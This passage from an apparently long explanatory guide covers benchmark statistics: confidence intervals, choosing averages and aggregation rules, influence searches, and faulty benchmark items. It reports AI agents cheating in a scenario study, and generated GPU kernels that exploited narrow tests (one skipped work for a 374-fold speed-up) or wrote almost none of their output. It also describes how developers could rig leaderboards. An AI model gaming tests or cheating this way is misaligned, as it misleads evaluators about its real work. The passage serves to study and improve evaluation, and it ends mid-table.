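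This uncertainty is too small to explain the range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Even in the worst case, where Gemini 3.8 Flash either always or never cheats in a given scenario, its standard error is only 9.7 points, and the normal interval runs from about 44% to 82%. The order near the top is much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with a published interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is just below that interval, but it is also uncertain. A paired comparison, scenario by scenario, would test whether Sol cheats less than Opus.

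### What the interval leaves out

All these calculations treat the items as a random draw from the tasks the claim covers. Gray Swan's researchers wrote their own scenarios, so the intervals apply at best to other scenarios the same people might have written. The intervals don't show how often agents cheat in offices, where opportunities to cheat may be rarer or more tempting.

Suppose a benchmark's items are slightly too easy, so that a model's expected score is 80% when its true accuracy on the target population is 77%. Adding more equally easy items narrows the confidence interval around 80%, so the interval contains 77% less often.

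| Items | Half-width of the 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 points | 93% |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 61% |
| 5,000 | 1.1 points | Less than 0.1% |

A three-point error is modest for a badly matched benchmark. In the invented company's case, the wrong mix of bug fixes and features moved the score by 16 points.

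## Choosing how to average errors and combine tasks

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty of one particular summary, usually the plain mean. Other summaries of the same results can be several times larger or smaller, and they can put a different model first. Suppose a model's forecasts for eight deliveries are wrong by these numbers of minutes:

1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 55

The table lists six ways to summarise these invented errors and the value each gives if the worst error grows from 55 minutes to 550.

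| Summary | Calculation | Worst is 55 | Worst is 550 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the errors and divide by how many there are | 10.0 | 71.9 | 0% |
| Root mean square error | Square the errors, take the mean, then the square root | 19.9 | 194.5 | 0% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the N errors together and take the Nth root | 4.0 | 5.3 | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | Discard the lowest and highest eighth, then take the mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.5% |
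| Interquartile mean | Discard the lowest and highest quarter, then take the mean | 3.75 | 3.75 | 25% |
| Median | Sort the errors and take the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% |

The breakdown point is the share of items that must be bad before they can push the summary to any value. For the mean, one bad item is enough, so the breakdown point is close to 0% in a large benchmark. The bad value might come from a wrong answer key, a time in seconds that someone recorded as minutes, or a real failure of the model. The geometric mean also has a breakdown point of 0%, but it responds less to large errors. Making the worst error ten times larger raised it by only a third. It is more sensitive to very small errors, because a single error of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

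A high breakdown point hides real failures for the same reason it protects against bad data. The median above stays at 3.5 minutes even if the errors of 6, 8 and 55 minutes all become 10,000 minutes, which would make three of the eight parcels about a week late. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a model could fail completely on 499 without changing its median.

| Summary | Use it to find | It misleads when |
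|---|---|---|
| Mean | The total cost, if every extra minute costs the same | Faulty items supply most of the total |
| Root mean square error | The cost, if an error twice as large is four times as bad | Faulty items supply most of the total, or the cost doesn't grow that fast |
| Geometric mean | The typical factor, for ratios such as speed-ups | Total time matters, or some values are near zero |
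| Trimmed mean | The average on ordinary items | The discarded items are real failures |
| Interquartile mean | The average on the middle half of the items | Failures on the worst quarter matter |
| Median | The error on a typical item | Failures on up to half the items matter |

Trimming makes little sense when each item is scored as right or wrong. If a model gets 70% of items right, its scores are 70% ones and 30% zeros. Its interquartile mean is 90%, because trimming removes most of the zeros. Any model above 75% would get an interquartile mean of 100%, and any model that got more than half the items right would have a median of 100%.

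The root mean square error gives large errors even more influence than the mean does. In the example, the 55-minute error makes up 69% of the total error but 96% of the total squared error. The choice between them also affects which forecast is best. Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 110 minutes otherwise, and a model must give the same forecast every time.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
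|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (the median delivery) | 10 | 31.6 |
| 20 minutes (the mean delivery) | 18 | 30.0 |

Which of two forecasts is better can depend on the error measure. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes papers in which researchers take advantage of this, perhaps unintentionally. They train their own method to minimise absolute error, train its rivals to minimise squared error, and then compare all of them by mean absolute error. The new method may win only because it was the only one trained to minimise the measure used in the comparison.

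### Why rare large errors defeat small benchmarks

In a hypothetical population of tasks, a model has an error of 1 on 999 of every 1,000 items and an error of 1,000 on the remaining one. Its true mean error is (999 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) / 1,000, or about 2. A random benchmark of 500 items cannot produce that mean, because its mean error is 1 if it contains no high-error items and about 3 or more if it contains any.

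| Rare items in the benchmark | Chance | Mean error it reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.0 |
| One | 30% | 3.0 |
| Two or more | 9% | 5.0 or more |

The chance of missing the rare kind is 0.999^500, or 61%. Every error in such a benchmark is exactly 1, so the standard error is zero, the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0, and a reader can't tell from the results that anything is wrong. A benchmark with one rare item overstates the mean by half, but at least its interval is wide, from −0.9 to 6.9.

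Missing the rare items can also reverse a comparison between models. A second model with an error of 1.5 on every item is better on average, yet it loses on 61% of 500-item benchmarks. A benchmark needs about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one rare item, and about 100,000 to bring the standard error down to 0.1, or 5% of the true mean.

Switching to the median doesn't solve this. The median is 1 in practically every sample, which correctly describes the ordinary item but gives no information about the rare one. A mean that discards the top and bottom 1% behaves the same way. A benchmark builder who knows roughly where the large errors occur can do much better by oversampling those cases and reweighting the results.

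### Game-playing agents

Researchers have long compared game-playing agents on sets of Atari video games. They usually rescale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then average over the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined published results on 55 games and found that two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had scored above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 50/55, or 0.91, to the mean. An agent that got 50 on James Bond and 0 on the other 54 games would therefore have almost the same mean as one that matched the average human on all 55.

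On a smaller benchmark of 26 games, many researchers already used the median for this reason. The median of 26 scores is the midpoint of the middle two, so an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. It also varies a lot from one training run to the next, and most papers trained each agent only three or five times. Agarwal and colleagues trained agents 100 times each, then drew smaller sets of those runs to see how much the summary scores varied. When they artificially raised one agent's scores by 25%, it took about 25 runs for the median to show the improvement reliably, and a 10% improvement took 100 runs.

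They proposed the interquartile mean instead, calculated over every run of every game. With 26 games and 10 runs of each, there are 260 scores. The calculation discards the lowest 65 and the highest 65, then averages the other 130. This removes a freak score on James Bond but still uses half the scores, so the interquartile mean is steadier than a median. It is also less biased when there are few runs. For an agent called SPR, the expected median with three runs was 0.05 away from its value with 100 runs, while the interquartile mean was 0.006 away.

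The interquartile mean still ignores how badly an agent does on its worst quarter of scores, which probably come from the games that most need work. For readers who care about those games, the paper offers the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below human level, with any score above human level (1) counted as 1. Because of this cap, a very high score on James Bond can't help an agent more than a human-level score on any other game. The agents' ranking depended on the measure. Newer agents had improved on average, but they seemed to be doing worse on the games where they were still below human level.

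### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of units called residues, and a structure predictor estimates the position of each one. To score a prediction, researchers lay it over the experimentally measured structure and calculate the root mean square distance between matching atoms. A loose end of the chain can give a poor score to an otherwise excellent prediction.

DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 reports a trimmed error for predicted protein structures. The calculation aligns the predicted and experimental structures, keeps the 95% of residues with the smallest errors, aligns again on those, and repeats this five times. By this measure, AlphaFold 2's median error in a 2020 blind test was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

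A made-up example shows how much the trimming can matter. In a protein of 100 residues, most residues are 1 ångström out of place and a few are 20 ångströms out. For simplicity, the figures leave out the effect of realigning.

| Badly placed residues | Error over all residues | Error over the best 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 4.7 |

Dropping the worst 5% of residues completely hides five bad residues in a 100-residue protein, but not ten. The AlphaFold paper justifies trimming on the good grounds that some apparent errors are faults in the experimental structure, though it acknowledges that some of the removed residues are genuine mistakes. Trimming is unlikely to explain a lead of 0.96 Å to 2.8 Å, because it was applied to both methods. But the headline figure is a median over proteins of a trimmed error within each protein, so it is a poor guide to the worst parts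 of a structure or the worst predictions. In a protein of 300 residues, the discarded 5% is 15 residues, which could include the pocket where a drug is meant to bind.

### Runaway transcripts

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. A transcript can add any number of words, so the rate can go far above 100%. This happens when a model gets stuck repeating the same phrase.

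*PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested general audio models on 500 recordings of Persian speech. The table shows the results for the five models with downloadable weights.

| Model | Mean word error rate | Median | Transcripts that loop | Mean after removing the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 36% | 31% | 0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 232% | 100% | 0.6% | 101% |
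| Qwen2.5-3B | 420% | 100% | 2.0% | 93% |
| Gemma-E2B | 586% | 64% | 11.6% | 62% |
| Gemma-E4B | 889% | 50% | 13.4% | 58% |

Qwen3-30B has the lowest mean and median error, but the two measures rank the other models in opposite orders. Gemma-E4B has the worst mean and the second-best median, because the 13.4% of its transcripts that loop account for 86% of its mean error. For Qwen2.5-3B, 2.0% of the transcripts account for 47%. Sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement, since the 95% intervals for the means of Qwen2.5-7B (140% to 356%) and Gemma-E4B (692% to 1,096%) are far apart. Gemma-E4B transcribes the typical sentence better than Qwen2.5-7B but also produces more surplus text.

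Those means also depend on the limit on output length, because the looping models repeated themselves until they reached it. The limit was 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). If every loop ran to the limit, halving it would have cut Gemma-E4B's mean from 889% to roughly 500% without making the model any better at recognizing speech. A builder who reports a mean here should at least publish the limit. Reporting the share of transcripts that loop and the error rate on the rest is probably more useful, because a person checking transcripts can delete a loop at a glance but has to listen to the recording to find a wrong word.

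The average also depends on how missing answers are counted. GPT-4o refused 10% of the recordings it received. Its mean error rate is 38% with the refusals excluded and 56% with them included. Excluding them puts it close to Qwen3-30B, which never refused.

Even rare loops can raise the mean error rate substantially. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of transcripts in which people marked the models' invented text, found loops in only 1.1% of cases on average. At that frequency, looping transcripts with an error rate of 5,700%, like Gemma-E4B's, would add about 63 percentage points to the mean.

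### How much faster is the code?

Benchmarks for AI-written code often report speed-ups, meaning the old program's running time divided by the new one's. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the arithmetic mean is a poor summary of such ratios. If one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the speed-ups are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which looks like a gain of 25%. Their geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 0.5, or 1.0, so the two changes cancel.

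The arithmetic mean can also give contradictory results. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of the speed of AI-written software fixes, compares two sources of code using these same ratios. Source A has a mean speed-up of 1.25 over source B, but B also has a mean speed-up of 1.25 over A, so each appears faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1.0 in both directions.

Cancelling ratios is right only if each program matters equally, however long it runs. Suppose the program that became half as fast went from 100 seconds to 200, while the other went from 1 second to 0.5. The geometric mean is still 1.0, but the total time has nearly doubled, from 101 seconds to 200.5. Someone who has to run both programs should compare the totals. If all the programs originally took the same time, the harmonic mean gives the overall speed-up. It is the number of programs divided by the sum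 of 1/speed-up, so speed-ups of 0.5 and 2 give 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/2) = 0.8. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* notes that several related studies use the harmonic mean because they measure speed against a fixed expert solution.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on AI chips. Across 209 problems, the speed-ups have a geometric mean of 4.40, a median of 3.78 and a maximum of 1,062. The maximum alone would add 1,062/209 = 5.1 to an arithmetic mean, more than the entire geometric mean. Removing it would lower the geometric mean only to about 4.29. The median is also close to the geometric mean, so the claim that the gains are broad holds up.

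The benchmark that Qu and colleagues used ranks systems by a score with an upper limit instead. It needs an estimate of the fastest time the hardware allows. Let b be the baseline's time, k the new kernel's time and s the hardware limit:

score = (b − s) / ((k − s) + (b − s))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and one that fails scores 0. If the baseline takes 11 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, a kernel that takes 6 milliseconds scores 0.67 and one that takes 2 scores 0.91. No single problem can dominate the average, and failures count toward it. However, the score hardly changes once a kernel is fast. Going from 2 milliseconds to 1.1 nearly doubles the speed but adds only 0.08. Qu and colleagues chose not to guide their search by this score because it flattens out.

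A very large speed-up may also mean that the program skipped the work. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel could return them unchanged and get credit for a 374-fold speed-up. Among 100 problems, one such result adds 3.7 to the arithmetic mean and multiplies the geometric mean by about 1.06. The geometric mean is much less affected, but a few such results can still raise it noticeably. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5's kernels on more varied inputs, the model's geometric mean speed-up on the 100 simplest problems dropped from 1.37 to 1.17.

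A slow baseline distorts results more because it affects many items at once. With both the stricter tests and a baseline that used the chip's faster arithmetic, GPT-5.5's result over the whole benchmark fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than the standard software. Using a median or trimmed mean would not have corrected the original result.

A summary also depends on which items it covers. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found a kernel in their own results that had scored a 283-fold speed-up by writing only 0.3% of its output. After checking, they report a median speed-up of 1.235 over the 22 kernels with a verified speed-up, out of 56 problems. Since fewer than half the problems had a verified speed-up, a median over all 56 would have shown no gain. *KernelBenchX* (2026) takes the median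 over all correct kernels, fast or slow, and gets 1.0008.

*KernelGenBench* also leaves failures out of its speed-ups, as most such benchmarks do, because counting one failure as zero would make the geometric mean zero. The system with the highest overall speed-up in the main comparison, 1.02, solved 47% of the problems. The system that solved the most, 87%, had a speed-up of 0.78. These averages cover different sets of problems, and Zang and colleagues warn against ranking systems by them. A fair comparison would use the problems that both systems solved and report separately how many each failed.

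### Whether items or tasks get equal weight

Combining the tasks in a suite requires deciding how much each one counts. Suppose a model gets 90% on 1,000 grammar questions and 50% on 100 logic puzzles. Its overall score is 86% (950/1,100) if every question has the same weight, and 70% if every task does.

Weighting by item makes sense if the number of items of each kind reflects how often that kind of work comes up, but often it only reflects how easy the items were to collect. For this reason, *KernelGenBench* averages first over the test cases for each operation and then over the operations. Softmax, for example, has 18 test cases because the builders tried every combination of three shapes, three number formats and two settings, which is no reason to give it more weight. *S-DiverSe* (2026), a test of Spanish speech recognition, instead adds up the errors across all recordings, so groups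 of speakers with more speech in the collection count for more. This suits a claim about the collection as a whole, but a claim that a system works for every group requires a separate score for each group.

Two reasonable summaries of the same results can differ widely. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) tested whether background information, such as names and local vocabulary, helps AI systems transcribe old interview tapes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on 19 recordings, the median change in word error rate was only −0.4 percentage points, but when every word counted equally, the change was −9.5 points, which looks like a substantial improvement.

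The improvement came from transcripts that looped, repeating a passage between 46 and 3,924 times. Without the background information, 5 of the 19 recordings had error rates above 100%. Several of these partly recovered when the system received it, with one falling from 410% to 140%. The size of these changes did not affect the median over recordings but largely determined the word-weighted figure. Cochran and colleagues conclude that the information affected the loops and did not make the system better at recognising words, which could not be inferred from either figure alone.

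### Percentages of almost nothing

Converting errors to percentages puts tasks on the same scale, but it can create outliers. Suppose a shop sells 1 umbrella and 1,000 newspapers, and a model forecast 3 and 1,020. The errors are 200% and 2%, so the mean percentage error is 101%, almost all of it from overestimating umbrella sales by two. If no umbrellas had sold, the percentage error for umbrellas would be undefined because the calculation would divide by zero. Dividing the total error by the total sales gives 22/1,001, or 2.2%, which is more sensible for the shop as a whole but depends mostly on the newspaper forecast.

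Hewamalage and colleagues report that papers at leading AI conferences use mean percentage error even on data with values between −1 and 1, where it is clearly unsuitable. The measure also favors low forecasts because, for a quantity that can't be negative, a forecast of zero is never more than 100% wrong, while a forecast that is too high can be wrong by any percentage.

The word error rate is also a percentage, and its denominator, the number of words spoken, is tiny for short recordings. If someone says "yes" and the transcript is "thank you for watching", the error rate is 400%. *HALAS* found clusters of results at exact multiples of 100% because many of its recordings contain only a few words. Adding up the errors and the words across all recordings before dividing, as *S-DiverSe* does, reduces the influence of one-word recordings, but a transcript with a long loop of repeated words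 can still have a large influence.

Dividing by a reference score has the same weakness. If an average human barely beats random play at a game, dividing by that small gap turns a modest gain for the agent into a huge rescaled score. In the games study, Agarwal and colleagues found that dividing by an older agent's scores on Procgen, a set of 16 games, made the mean depend heavily on a few games. They recommend rescaling between the lowest and highest possible scores instead, which keeps every result between 0 and 1.

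### Ranks that depend on the rivals

Even when every task is scored on the same scale, which model ranks first can depend on how the task scores are combined. In this invented suite, the scores are percentages of items answered correctly.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 20 | 60.0 | 80 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 40 | 63.3 | 75 |

B has the higher mean and A has the higher median. A's median would be the same if its score on the third task were 0% instead of 20%. Someone who will use the model equally for all three tasks should prefer B, since it will get more items right in total. Someone who will use it only for the first two should prefer A and doesn't need a combined score.

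Some leaderboards use the mean win rate instead of averaging scores. A model's win rate on a task is the share of other models it beats, and the mean win rate averages this share over the tasks. With only A and B, A wins two of its three comparisons. Suppose two weaker models join, C with scores of 70, 70 and 30, and D with scores of 65, 65 and 35.

| | Win rate with two models | Win rate with four models |
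|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 3 (67%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Model B | 1 of 3 (33%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

B is now ahead, although neither A nor B has changed. On the third task, A loses to every other model and B beats every other model, so each new model adds to B's lead there. A developer could exploit this by submitting extra models whose weaknesses raise the ranking of its main model.

Pairwise majority prevents that problem. It ranks A above B if A does at least as well as B on at least half the tasks, regardless of which other models are present. But the resulting ranking can be cyclic. If three models rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three tasks.

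### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, May 2026) compares these rules by how well they resist cheating. It draws on social choice theory, the study of voting rules, and treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. In this framework, a developer who trains a model on a task's test items is like someone bribing a voter.

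For each model on a leaderboard, they calculated the smallest number of tasks on which it would need a perfect score to come first if all other scores stayed the same. One leaderboard ranked 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the other ranked 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives this number for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU, of 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 tasks |
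|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean is sensitive to a few large gains. A model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points across 24 tasks needs 24 × 5 = 120 more points in total to catch up, and it can get them by going from 40% to 100% on two tasks. The same two gains would raise its mean win rate much less, since on each task it can only overtake the models that were ahead of it.

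The median resisted cheating no better than the mean on BIG-Bench Hard, even though it has the highest breakdown point of any summary here. Gordienko and colleagues use the higher of the two middle scores as the median, so perfect scores on any 12 of the 24 tasks always give a model a perfect median. A summary that resists a few outliers may still be open to cheating, because a developer who knows the rule can choose exactly which tasks to improve and how many.

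Most of the 4,507 models are too far from first place for anyone to bother cheating on their behalf. Among models near the top, the differences between aggregation methods are less consistent. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of models that could come first by training on five tasks or fewer was 0.98% under the mean, 1.04% under the median, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. On MMLU, it was 14% (three of the 22 models) under the mean and 5% under the mean win rate, which is one model and must be the one already in first place. So the mean win rate is still harder to game than the mean near the top, where it matters most, but pairwise majority may be as good as the mean win rate or better.

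The calculation also assumes the best case for the developer. In practice, training on leaked items may raise a score only partly and can make the model worse at other tasks, so the real numbers are probably higher under every rule.

HELM, a group of benchmarks from Stanford University, first used the mean win rate because its tasks had different measures that were hard to average. In 2025, its new Capabilities leaderboard used the mean score instead, because win rates depended on which models were present and changed with small differences in scores. A win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 40 points, so nearly tied models can swap places over a trivial difference. When a suite's scores share a meaningful scale, the mean is easier to interpret, and private test items are a better way to handle the risk of cheating. The case for the win rate is stronger when the scales can't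 be compared or the test items are public.

Publishing the score on each task lets readers apply their own weights, whichever rule the builder picks. The builder should also pick the rule before seeing the results, because choosing between the mean and the median afterwards can often determine which model wins. Cochran and colleagues registered their measures and fixed their scoring code before scoring the full set of transcripts. Their main result for Gemini was therefore the change of −0.4 points, and they labelled the more impressive −9.5 as a later addition.

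## Finding and judging the few items that move the score

A trimmed mean discards extreme items without anyone inspecting them. These items are usually worth inspecting, because one that moves the score may have a wrong answer in the key or may show the most important failure in the benchmark.

### Sorting the items and removing them one at a time

The first step is to sort the items by error and work out how much of the total comes from the worst 1% and 5%. The table does this for an invented benchmark of 1,000 delivery forecasts with an average error of 10 minutes. The last column gives roughly what to expect if errors follow a bell curve centered on zero.

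| Items | Total error (minutes) | Share of all error | Share under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 | 1,450 | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Worst 10 (1%) | 4,000 | 40% | 4% |
| Worst 50 (5%) | 5,500 | 55% | 15% |
| All 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The next step is to recompute the score without each item in turn. For a mean, this takes no new runs of the model. If xᵢ is the error on item i and n is the number of items, removing item i lowers the mean by:

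(xᵢ − mean) / (n − 1)

Removing the worst forecast lowers the mean by (1,450 − 10) / 999 = 1.44 minutes, to 8.56. For a forecast with a below-average error, the same calculation gives a negative number, which means that removing it raises the mean.

The same formula works for right-or-wrong scoring, but it is less useful there. All failures have the same influence on the score, so the formula can't identify which ones to inspect. For example, if a model solves 24 of 30 problems, removing any one of its six failures raises the score by 2.8 points, and removing any success lowers it by 0.7.

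Evaluators can check a comparison between two models by applying the formula to the difference between the models' errors on each item. Suppose a second model has an average error of 9 minutes on the same 1,000 deliveries, so its total error is 1,000 minutes lower than the first model's. If it was off by only 50 minutes on the delivery that the first model missed by 1,450, that delivery contributes 1,400 minutes to its lead. Without that delivery, the first model's average error is 0.4 minutes lower than the second's.

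When the score is a plain mean, sorting also finds the smallest set of items whose removal changes the winner. An evaluator can remove items one at a time, starting with the one that most favours the leader, until the order changes. In the earlier invented example of 500 questions, A alone was right on 40 and B alone on 20, so removing 21 questions (4.2%) puts B ahead.

### Searching when the score is not an average

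Some scores come from a statistical model fitted to all the data at once, so removing one data point changes every estimate. This makes it impractical to test every small set of data points by refitting the model without it. An analysis of 400 data points has about a billion possible sets of four, and refitting without each set would take over 33 years at one second per fit.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, offer an approximate search that needs only one or two full runs of the analysis:

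1. Run the analysis with a weight of 1 on every data point. A weight of 0 would mean leaving the point out.
2. Calculate each point's influence score, which is the rate at which the result changes as that point's weight moves slightly away from 1. Calculus gives this without a rerun.
3. Choose the largest share of the data to remove, such as 1%. Sort the points by influence score and select those whose removal would push the result furthest towards the opposite conclusion.
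4. Add up the selected scores to predict the total change.
5. Remove the selected points and rerun the analysis.

For a plain mean, the influence score is (xᵢ − mean) / n, which is almost the same as the exact effect of removal, (xᵢ − mean) / (n − 1). The approximation can be worse for other analyses, but if the conclusion changes in the step 5 rerun, it depends on the selected points however rough the approximation was.

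Broderick and colleagues tried the search on a study of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. The study estimated that access to loans lowered household business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. The search picked out one household and predicted that removing it would raise the estimate by $4.95, to a gain of $0.40. Rerunning the analysis without that household gave the same $0.40. The standard error fell to $3.19, so that household had accounted for about 70% of the estimate's variance.

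A change of sign is not very surprising, because the original estimate was already compatible with zero. Removing 15 households is more striking, because it turns the result into a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55. This result is not evidence that the loans helped, since the search chose those households to produce a gain. It does show that a small group of unusual households could have changed the study's conclusion.

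### Why a confidence interval does not replace the search

Adding items to a benchmark narrows the confidence interval but does not similarly shrink the effect of removing the most influential 1% of items. If the per-item differences between two models are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, removing the 1% of items that most favour the leader lowers the lead by about 0.027σ, however many items there are.

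| Items | Margin of error for the lead | Shift from removing 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.088σ | 0.027σ |
| 5,300 | 0.027σ | 0.027σ |
| 50,000 | 0.009σ | 0.027σ |

On a benchmark of 50,000 items, a lead of 0.02σ is statistically clear, but removing fewer than 500 items, under 1% of the total, can reverse it. On a small benchmark, the confidence interval is usually the stricter check. With fewer than about 380 items, removing 1% cannot reverse a statistically clear lead, however the differences are distributed.

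Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of the data could overturn several published results in economics, while others survived the removal of 5% or 10%. They advise against discarding the fragile results. A result that depends on a few data points may be correct for the people in the study and still be a poor guide to a slightly different population.

### Two votes out of 57,477

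Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the search to leaderboards based on votes. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a rating θ for each model:

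chance that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Removing two votes from a historical set of 57,477 changed which model ranked first. The original leader and runner-up were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the runner-up had lost both of the removed votes to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B.

Losses like these have a large influence because each vote pulls on a model's rating in proportion to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. If that chance is 95%, a win pulls the rating up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, which is 19 times as much.

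One of the two prompts was a question about how to make an installable Python package, and the other was a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's higher both times. For the CV prompt, most of the weaker model's suggestions had no particular connection to C++. The votes look odd, but whoever cast them may have had a reason, such as preferring a shorter answer.

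The table compares this leaderboard with others. The last column gives the number of trials, out of 100, in which the leader stayed first after Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the data.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share | Leader stays after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 100 |
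| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100 |

One can object that near-ties always flip easily. If two models are almost level, only a small set of votes separates them, and a search designed to find that set will succeed. Real errors and missing votes don't normally all favour the same side. The basketball result supports this objection, because nobody thinks the NBA's records are unreliable, yet removing 17 well-chosen games out of 109,892 changes the top team. Removing about 1,100 games at random never did.

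The objection is right that the figure of two removals mainly shows that the two GPT-4 previews were nearly level. Random removals show the same, since they changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials. After Huang and colleagues took out every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 further removals to change first place. With the second- to fifth-placed models all taken out, it took 63.

The size of the lead may also explain part of MT-bench's better result. MT-bench ranked only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been further apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters made it more stable, which is also plausible.

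The test can still prove that a model's first place depends on a handful of votes, in which case the leaderboard should report a tie. It also identifies which votes to read first. Reading them matters more for a public leaderboard than for basketball, because developers have a motive to influence the votes, and the resulting errors could all favour one model.

A failed search does not prove that a ranking is stable. The approximate search may miss points that have a large effect together even though none stands out alone, a problem known as masking. The true minimum for MT-bench could therefore be lower than 92.

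### Reading the items

Influence only identifies which items to inspect. To find out why an item matters, someone has to read the task, the reference answer, the model's output and the log of the run. The cause may be an error in the answer key, a broken grader, a crashed run, a model that exploited the scoring, or a real failure.

Crashed runs are the easiest to overlook, because a score file may record both a crash and a wrong answer as zero. Empty outputs, runs that stopped at exactly the time limit, and a cluster of failures within the same hour are reasons to check the logs.

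In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions in 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They ran several leading models on the benchmarks and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

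One arithmetic problem, for example, states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. Another refers to ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Corrected | Average errors per model before | After | Errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
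| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Faulty questions caused most of the apparent errors on SVAMP and SQuAD2.0, but few of those on Winograd. A benchmark builder therefore can't tell whether the last few percent of errors come from faulty questions or real model mistakes without reading them.

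Some of the real failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number, and rounded it up anyway. In one problem, it calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses but answered 738. On similar problems where the right answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but it is still worth checking the remaining errors before retiring a benchmark. Developers had been retiring such benchmarks because they assumed those errors were mostly faults in the questions.

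Auditors make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their audit results on 100 mathematics questions with those from an earlier audit by human experts. The two audits disagreed on one question, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Tests that reject correct code

Another weak point of programming benchmarks is that hidden tests decide whether a solution passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%).

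| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
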